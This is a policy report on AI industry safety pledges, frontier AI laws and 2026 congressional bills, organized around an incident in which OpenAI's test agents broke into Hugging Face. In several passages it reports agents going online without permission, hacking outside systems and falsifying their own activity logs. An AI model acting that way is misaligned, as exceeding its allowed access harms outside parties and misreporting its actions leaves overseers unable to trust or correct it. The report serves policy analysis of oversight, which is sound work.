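In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the first set of promises. They scored the public disclosures of all 16 signatories against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

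These scores measure what companies showed the public, so they may understate what some of them did. This is most likely for security, because publishing detailed defenses also helps thieves. Still, customers and legislators have little reason to rely on a promise if nobody outside the company can see whether it was kept.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks published under the Seoul commitments. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from the other frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most frameworks didn't state how much risk the company would accept or which results would make it pause development, although the Seoul pledge depends on those decisions. The study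 graded the plans, not the companies' conduct, so a low score doesn't mean that a company failed to follow its plan.

Some companies have also weakened their commitments or delayed meeting them. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

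OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first check that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would announce any such change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. *Time* reported that the company promised instead to match its competitors' safety efforts, disclose more about risks, and delay development if it was ahead of other developers and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

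Both companies made their caution depend partly on what their rivals do, as the two-firm game described earlier would predict. Such a change is defensible, because in Gan's model a single company that slows down gets only part of the safety benefit. But if every company promises to be careful only while the others are, one careless company can release all of them from their promises.

### The White House accord

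On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a new voluntary agreement at the White House. The chief executives Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia) signed for their companies, as did Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

Journalists have used two names for this agreement. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Both accounts give the same date, signatories and four layers of checks, and both include the remark that the measures might one day become law. Mascellino (2026),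 in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump published the two-page document on Truth Social, with one page for signatures.

The agreement asks each company to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in deployment. They also have to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
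2. An internal team confirms that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* carries the same ANI report and describes the layers as things that companies "must" do. ANI uses that word in its own text, outside the passages it quotes. The accord itself uses the language of advice, stating that companies "should implement" the layers. The signatories are firmer at the end, where they state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

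OpenAI's failures in June show how the layers might work. The monitoring tool that flagged its agents on June 27 was already part of the first layer. A second-layer team that reviewed alarms quickly could have asked why nobody had stopped the test. An outside auditor might also have found the weakness, but an audit once or twice a year would probably have come too late to prevent the break-in two weeks later.

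The accord's fourth layer, under which the people who run the controls should also report to independent directors, might have mattered most at OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If a warning goes only to executives, they can stop it from going further. Independent directors have less to lose from a late release. But they still owe their duties to the company, and none of the four layers involves telling a victim, a regulator or the public what the auditors found.

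### Who enforces the accord?

The accord has no public enforcer and no penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) adds that the accord names no auditors. Each company can therefore choose its own auditors.

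Trump expects companies to police one another because "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He has a point when an agent harms the company's own customers. But the studies of pollution suggest that reputation restrains companies much less when the damage falls on outsiders. Hugging Face was such an outsider, as it had no part in the test that led to the break-in there.

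He also argued that outsiders would find it very hard to inspect such complex models. Bringing in outside experts can reduce this difficulty. INPO staffs its inspections partly with engineers from other utilities, and three outside researchers reconstructed much of the Hugging Face attack after six days at OpenAI.

Some existing law could enforce the accord indirectly. If a company falsely told customers that it had passed an independent audit, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, even though no law required the audit. But Duball notes that Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, and left out the FTC. Five days after the signing, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The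 force could in principle check whether companies keep their promises, though Trump had just said that they should police themselves.

Private lawsuits put more direct pressure on companies. A class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer fraud law, a claim that doesn't depend on the accord.

The accord's defenders mostly present it as a first step. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described it as a statement of principles that sets expectations, and argued that it would provide needed oversight and transparency. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI,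 went further, saying that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The defenders can also point out that the accord covers all three companies whose models run most AI agents, and that it calls for outside auditing, which most agents lacked in 2025. Employees and journalists can hold a company to a clear list of duties, and a legislature could later copy the list into law, as states did with the engineers' boiler code.

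Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, takes the opposite view. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the developers' decisions. The accord does little to change that race because it sets no common pace and no minimum standard for audits. A company that pays for a thorough audit may still lose time to a rival that chooses an easy one. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually help.

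### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a new industry body to set a minimum standard for audits, among other things. The idea came from an essay that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, posted on July 14, 2026. He proposed a US-led standards body similar to FINRA, which regulates brokers under a government agency. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that the essay prompted the companies' talks.

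Those talks were therefore already under way when concern about AI surged in September. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* also reports that they began before Amodei publicly called on September 12 for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

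Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a standards body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. By September 24, the companies were going ahead without government oversight, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

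The body is meant to set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and to certify outside auditors. This would fill several of the gaps in the accord. Auditors who wanted to keep their certification would have a reason to be strict, and companies would report incidents in a common form. The companies haven't explained what the body could do to a member that failed a test or hid an incident.

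The plan changes a great deal without the federal overseer. Expulsion from FINRA puts a broker out of business only because the law requires membership. An AI company expelled from a private body could keep selling the same model. Antitrust law may also limit how hard three leading companies can press a smaller competitor, which is one reason to have a public agency approve the rules.

Meta's Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against creating the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). About two weeks later he signed the accord, under which Meta can pick its own auditor. Companies outside the founding group might understandably worry about the standards body, since three of their competitors would write the tests their models had to pass. But if Meta and xAI stay out, the standards will bind only the companies that already wanted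 them, as happened with DNA synthesis, where careful firms followed a protocol and others ignored it.

Industry leaders have suggested other ways to check on AI companies. Musk proposed that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Amodei wants outside teams to have "employee-like access" to a developer to verify whether it keeps its commitments. Musk's idea would supply expert inspectors, as INPO does, but it would let direct rivals examine unreleased products. Amodei's would protect secrets better if the teams had no ties to a competitor.

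Failed tests also need to have consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants a way to tell outsiders about failed checks and a requirement to fix the problems they find. Without these, a company could fail the new body's test and still release the model.

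In early December 2026, the Standards Authority was still a plan, with no public sign of a launch.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest joint pledge has a broader stated aim, a "human-centred approach" to developing and using AI. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, December 4, 2026) reports that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to ten principles for responsible AI development. Negotiations began about two months earlier, after King Charles III invited participants to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organizes conferences on UK-US relations, drafted the text.

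General principles may help companies and critics agree on what counts as good conduct. They are less useful for preventing specific accidents, because an inspector can't easily measure whether a company has been human-centred. The foundation that drafted the principles has no legal power to inspect or punish AI companies.

### Which plans came before the harm?

The table compares the date of each step with the attack on Hugging Face, which took place from July 11 to 13, 2026.

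| Step | Date | Timing | Did the incidents prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 3 years before | No |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 26 months before | No |
| Hassabis's proposal | July 14, 2026 | The day after, but 2 days before the public knew | Almost certainly not |
| White House accord | September 29, 2026 | 11 weeks after | Largely |
| Standards Authority | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | At least 5 months after | Not at first, but they added pressure |
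| Dumfries House Principles | December 2026 | Nearly 5 months after | Unclear |

The accord is the clearest response to harm, and both its date and its text support this. The 2023 commitments already covered testing for dangerous hacking abilities. The accord adds that companies should stop their own models from getting into other people's systems, as had happened over the summer. Mascellino also connects that wording to the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

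Six companies and a president agreed on the accord about as quickly as Congress passed the Steamboat Act after the Moselle explosion in 1838. Neither the accord nor the Act gave its inspectors detailed criteria.

The earlier pledges show that AI companies didn't need an accident before making joint promises. They did have warnings from researchers and a chance to influence a new administration policy, and the promises required little of them. Effectiveness is a harder test, and the early pledges do badly on it. Companies had promised to look for dangerous abilities and share what they learned about risks, yet several let agents reach real systems during the tests meant to measure those abilities.

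### How the arrangements compare with INPO and FINRA

In other industries, self-regulation worked best when staying out put a company at a disadvantage, independent experts did the inspections, and someone outside the industry could act on their findings.

| Arrangement | Cost of staying out | Who inspects | Outsider who can act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | Bad publicity | The company, with some outside testers | None |
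| Seoul commitments | Bad publicity | The company | None under the pledge; regulators where a law now applies |
| Frontier Model Forum | Less shared information | Nobody | None |
| White House accord | Bad publicity | An auditor the company chooses | None |
| Standards Authority, as planned | Not settled | Auditors the body certifies | None, since the federal overseer dropped out |
| Dumfries House Principles | Bad publicity | Nobody with legal powers | None |

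Coverage is also uneven. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges but not the accord. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul pledge, but no Chinese company signed the White House one. The accord doesn't cover the contractors who build tests, such as Irregular, whose setup was involved in all four of Anthropic's intrusions. A developer could extend its own controls to contractors, as Anthropic has started to do, but the accord includes no specific commitment to do so.

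Like the nuclear utilities, AI companies share a reputation, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. The Hugging Face break-in brought political attention to all the AI companies, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. But unlike the utilities, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and guard their methods, so they have less to gain from helping a careless rival improve.

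The Standards Authority has the best chance of meeting these conditions, even without a new law, if powerful customers support it. Insurers could refuse to cover agents whose developer lacked a certificate, much as the nuclear utilities' insurer made INPO membership hard to avoid. Large companies and government departments could require a certificate before buying, which would create the penalty that the founders have left out. These buyers would need to see at least a summary of the results, but the companies haven't said whether anyone outside the body would see one.

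The signatories could make the accord more credible without waiting for the new body. Each could name its auditor, publish the questions it asked the auditor to answer and report what it fixed. This would cost far less than OpenAI's pause in training, and it would let outsiders score the 2026 promises much as Wang and colleagues scored those of 2023. A weak program would also be less likely to forestall a law by looking stronger than it is.

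## What did governments require before the 2026 incidents?

Breaking the joint promises that AI companies made from 2023 onward carried no legal penalty, but by July 2026 the largest developers also had legal duties. California and the European Union had binding rules in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. New York and Illinois had passed laws that take effect in January 2027. All four regulate the companies that build the most capable models.

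| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
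| Reportable incident | Four kinds, three of which require actual harm | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, basic rights or critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
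| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies had promised such frameworks in Seoul, but California can now fine a company that doesn't follow its own. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Large developers must also send the state, normally every three months, confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

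Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
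- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit the behavior, and only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final version of the RAISE Act, copies these four categories. It also adds an office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must pay for the office and will have to file a disclosure statement with it before they can operate a frontier model in the state.

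In the EU, the AI Act sets the general duty to report, and a code of practice fills in the details. A company can sign the code or show in some other way that it complies with the Act. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. Under the code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The report has to explain the chain of events, and a final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident. California requires little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

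The fines differ even more. In California, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in worldwide revenue up to $300 million.

Singapore's voluntary guidance of January 2026 was the only one of these frameworks written specifically for agents. It advised limiting what an agent can access, which addresses what went wrong at OpenAI more directly than anything in SB 53.

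### Why legislators could act early

California first tried to pass a much stronger law. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, keep a way to shut them down, and pay for outside audits every year. An analysis by the California State Assembly described the models it targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Eight of the state's members of Congress made the same point against the bill, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI's leaders also opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

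Newsom then asked a group of experts for a report, which they finished in June 2025. Wiener based SB 53 on it, and Newsom signed the bill that September. Replit's agent had deleted a customer's database by then, but there is no sign that this influenced the law. The bill's findings cite the growing abilities of AI models and how unevenly companies were keeping their voluntary promises, and they mention no accident.

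Those promises made the law easier to pass. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to turn existing commitments into law and "establish a level playing field". Anthropic supported it for a similar reason, in a letter reproduced in an analysis for the California Legislature (2025). The company argued that without the law, developers might cut back their safety work to compete, and that the choice was whether to develop AI governance "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". In the two-firm game described earlier, Anthropic is the careful firm asking for a penalty that also applies to its rival. It also helped that Anthropic would have to change very little to comply.

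Legislators also had a prepared proposal and a persistent sponsor, two of the conditions that Kingdon associated with successful policy. After the veto, both sides had a year to find a version the governor would sign.

### What they gave up

The legislature's analysis lists what SB 53 lost in its last round of amendments. Among other changes, legislators:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
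- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- removed contractors from the protections for whistleblowers;
- kept companies' assessments of risks from internal use out of public view.

Three business groups still objected, arguing that the revenue threshold would miss small companies with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek, and that a $1 million penalty was too much for what might be a paperwork error. The first objection is sound if the purpose is to catch dangerous models, though the groups wanted lighter rules in most other respects.

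New York's law shrank in a similar way. The 2025 version of the bill required reports even when serious harm was only possible, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenses, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Governor Kathy Hochul thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also points to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amendments brought the Act into line with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute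 Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

In the first week of July 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face, the governor of Illinois signed a law modeled on those of the other two states, but with an added requirement for an independent audit every year. Illinois was the first state to require this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits don't begin until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). But legislators had agreed to them before the public knew of any of that summer's break-ins, so it doesn't always take a scandal for a state to require audits.

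### The federal government

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and the Trump administration was trying to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed the Act shortly after a presidential order aimed at limiting state AI regulation. The December 2025 order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so California's stayed in force.

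The following June, the administration issued a new order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis by Lawfare. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system.

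The withdrawal shows how quickly a government can act under existing powers, but the order applied to only one company and gave other developers no general standard to follow. Controlling releases also does little about risks during testing, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The federal framework didn't fill that gap. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by models they hadn't yet released. The White House planned to keep the text private, and even the companies it had consulted were largely relying on their memory of it.

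### How the laws handled the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI did not have to report the break-in to California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category, deception, could have applied.

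Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked in July whether the incident met each condition of that category, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but it wasn't yet clear whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The test measured hacking ability and wasn't designed to elicit an attack on a real company, which arguably met another condition. The hardest condition to show was a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the agents had done little damage.

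The case for a mandatory report became stronger later in August, about two weeks after Snow gave his answer, when outside investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. Arnold and Llerena had already identified a problem with the law. It doesn't require a company to report anything until the company knows whether a model was deceptive and how dangerous the deception was, but investigators often need a report to find that out.

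Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He may be right, but he wrote the bill, and no court ever interpreted it. His claim is more persuasive when it comes to audits, because an outside auditor might have asked about the warnings OpenAI saw in May and June.

According to GovAI, OpenAI told the EU about the break-in, but it is doubtful that the Act required it to. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably didn't, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. This is not certain, because Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models they name in the attack as unreleased, and because OpenAI has signed the code of practice, whose commitment on incidents covers "the entire model lifecycle". The Commission would need to settle the question, and its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on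 August 2, about three weeks after the attack.

OpenAI also filed a report on its agents' use of the German wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission would not disclose when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it on time. Outside researchers had found the incident, and a duty to report is of little use when a company hasn't noticed a problem or keeps quiet about it.

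Shorter deadlines wouldn't have helped much once the attack on Hugging Face was over. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and told the public the next day. If the incident had been reportable under all three sets of rules, reports would have been due on July 23 in New York, July 25 under the EU code and August 4 in California. The rules would have made more difference if they had covered the earlier warnings. In late May, OpenAI saw an agent going online without permission. Even with a 15-day deadline, a report would have been due by mid-June, a month before the attack.

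### What GovAI recommends

GovAI's brief concludes that existing rules don't reliably ensure that companies report serious incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that other developers learn from them. Even the EU doesn't require an outside investigation, and developers don't have to routinely share what they learn. The brief makes seven recommendations, each corresponding to a problem that came up in 2026.

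| Recommendation | Where it would have mattered |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI had three warnings before the attack |
| Include training, testing and internal use | The attack happened during an internal test |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI chose the 18 days that outside investigators could examine |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its source | Researchers couldn't establish whose agents were behind suspicious activity on September 16 |
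| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic found its intrusions by searching old test records |
| Try out legal protection for candid, early reports | OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in |
| Require a plan to fix the failure, check that the company follows it, and share the lessons | Anthropic and OpenAI both had incidents in tests built by the same contractor |

Near misses seem the most valuable addition, because they offer a chance to act before anyone gets hurt, but they are also the hardest to define. The EU code's definition sets no minimum level of danger, so it could include many events. AISI alone found 19 cases of agents exceeding their permissions in four days. If every such case were reportable, a small state office might struggle to find the important ones. California's Office of Emergency Services has defended SB 53 on similar grounds, saying it was never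 meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena would select incidents by how much they reveal, for example about an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard. They would let companies send a brief notice first and the details later, or combine less urgent cases in a periodic report. This also addresses much of the business groups' complaint that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days.

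Another concern is that incident reports could expose companies to lawsuits, as Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. A representative of the Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, replied that reporting can help a company prove it acted reasonably. A report could do either, depending on what it reveals. The European Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That doesn't stop a victim from suing, so GovAI wants to test stronger protection. The protection would have to be narrow, or a company could avoid paying for harm by reporting it first.

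Business groups also fear that criminals or foreign governments could steal the reports. States already keep them confidential, which limits what the public can learn. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. Even if the break-in had been reportable, the state might not have told Californians anything about it.

### Were the early laws effective?

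California, New York, Illinois and the EU passed binding rules for frontier developers before any known agent incident as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. No disaster, and apparently no agent accident of any kind, prompted them. However, the laws do less well on the four tests of an effective rule.

These rules cover the companies whose models run most agents, but generally not the contractors that test those models or the firms that build products with them. There is also little sign that the rules changed companies' behavior. SB 53 mainly formalized what leading developers already did, and in February 2026 it didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause training. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

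In July 2026, no American law in force required an independent check, and California's penalties for a breach were small. The EU's enforcement powers hadn't started, so its penalties were still theoretical. Now that the Commission can demand information and impose large fines, the EU's rules come closest to passing all four tests, but their exemption for testing could exclude the most serious incident so far.

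These laws show that governments sometimes bind AI developers before harm occurs. But legislators got the laws passed early partly by giving up the audits, larger fines and broader reporting that would have made them effective, so it may still be true that effective rules come only after harm.

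## What have governments done since the incidents?

By early December 2026, nearly five months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Congress had not passed a law in response. It had many proposals to choose from, and several went further than any American rule in force in July.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | Senator Warner introduces bills on AI agents and on testing | Neither became law |
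| July 23 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Its sponsor was still revising it in November |
| September 11 | Reuters reports the terms of a Senate draft | Talks stalled within three weeks |
| September 16 | Senator Kennedy tries to pass a "kill switch" bill | Senator Paul objected |
| September 29 | Warner tries to pass a bill on AI risk | Senator Cruz objected |
| October 7 | Senator Cantwell publishes a framework | It has no legislative text yet |
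| November 19 | Representative Trahan summarizes a new version of the FRONTIER Act | The full text was still to come |

### Bills that were nearly ready in July

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, the bill came out of a broader plan, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call covered a draft of that plan on June 4 in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which means much of the bill predates the break-in. One cosponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, still used the break-in to argue for the bill. In a press release from Trahan's office, she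 called the break-in "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

Washington had started to take AI risk more seriously before the public knew of any break-in. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. This suggests that the federal drafting began partly because of a warning about what a model could do, rather than harm a model had already done.

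Warner's bill on shopping agents was part of a larger package that also included the Secure A.I. Development Act. In remarks prepared for July 21, he said the worst national security failures often come when officials "recognize a threat but fail to act until after a crisis", according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require companies to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. A company that failed to do so would have a week to comply before facing fines of at least $100,000 a day.

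Neither that duty nor the June executive order would have covered the internal test that led to the Hugging Face attack. The bill defines a safety incident broadly enough to include near misses, but reporting them would be voluntary.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in the same week. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it if a model might cause catastrophic harm. But a switch helps only if someone uses it, and OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the June 27 alarm.

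### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in July, sets three levels of duties. Larger developers must also meet the requirements for smaller ones.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report with each new model |
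| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months |

The bill copies the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's SB 53, but it would make a loss of control or a theft of model weights reportable even if nobody died or was injured. The Hugging Face break-in, which fell below California's threshold, would probably have counted as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define that term.

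Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the June draft had allowed 15 days. The break-in may not be the reason for the change, because New York's law already had a 72-hour deadline and the bill's text is dated July 22, only a day after OpenAI's disclosure.

The bill is stricter than SB 53 in other ways. It would allow a fine of up to $1 million for every day a violation continued, not just for each violation. The evaluators would also have to look at risks from a company's internal use of its models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the development or use of the model, at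 first for up to 45 days.

Supporters of licensed evaluators argue that legislators can't keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to a statement on Capitol Releases. But evaluators might compete by being lenient, since each company would choose and hire its own. To try to prevent this, the bill would let the government revoke an evaluator's license if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, so evaluators, like nineteenth-century boiler insurers, would have something to lose from a careless inspection.

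Under the bill, a company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expected its model to cure several diseases could use this standard to justify a very large risk.

The bill would also take time to work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the official who would write the rules and license the evaluators. Large developers would have a year after the bill became law to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits, so even if Congress passed it in early 2027, those deadlines wouldn't arrive until early 2028.

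### Two objections in September

The next round of activity followed warnings as much as harm. In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that some legislators were "jolted awake" by this. Her sources thought only one bill had a chance before 2027. Its negotiators were Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

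*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Reuters' reporting on a draft Senate bill. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators hadn't published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

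The Senate can pass a bill immediately by unanimous consent, unless a senator objects. On September 16, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. The bill would have required companies to have a way to shut down a rogue AI. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

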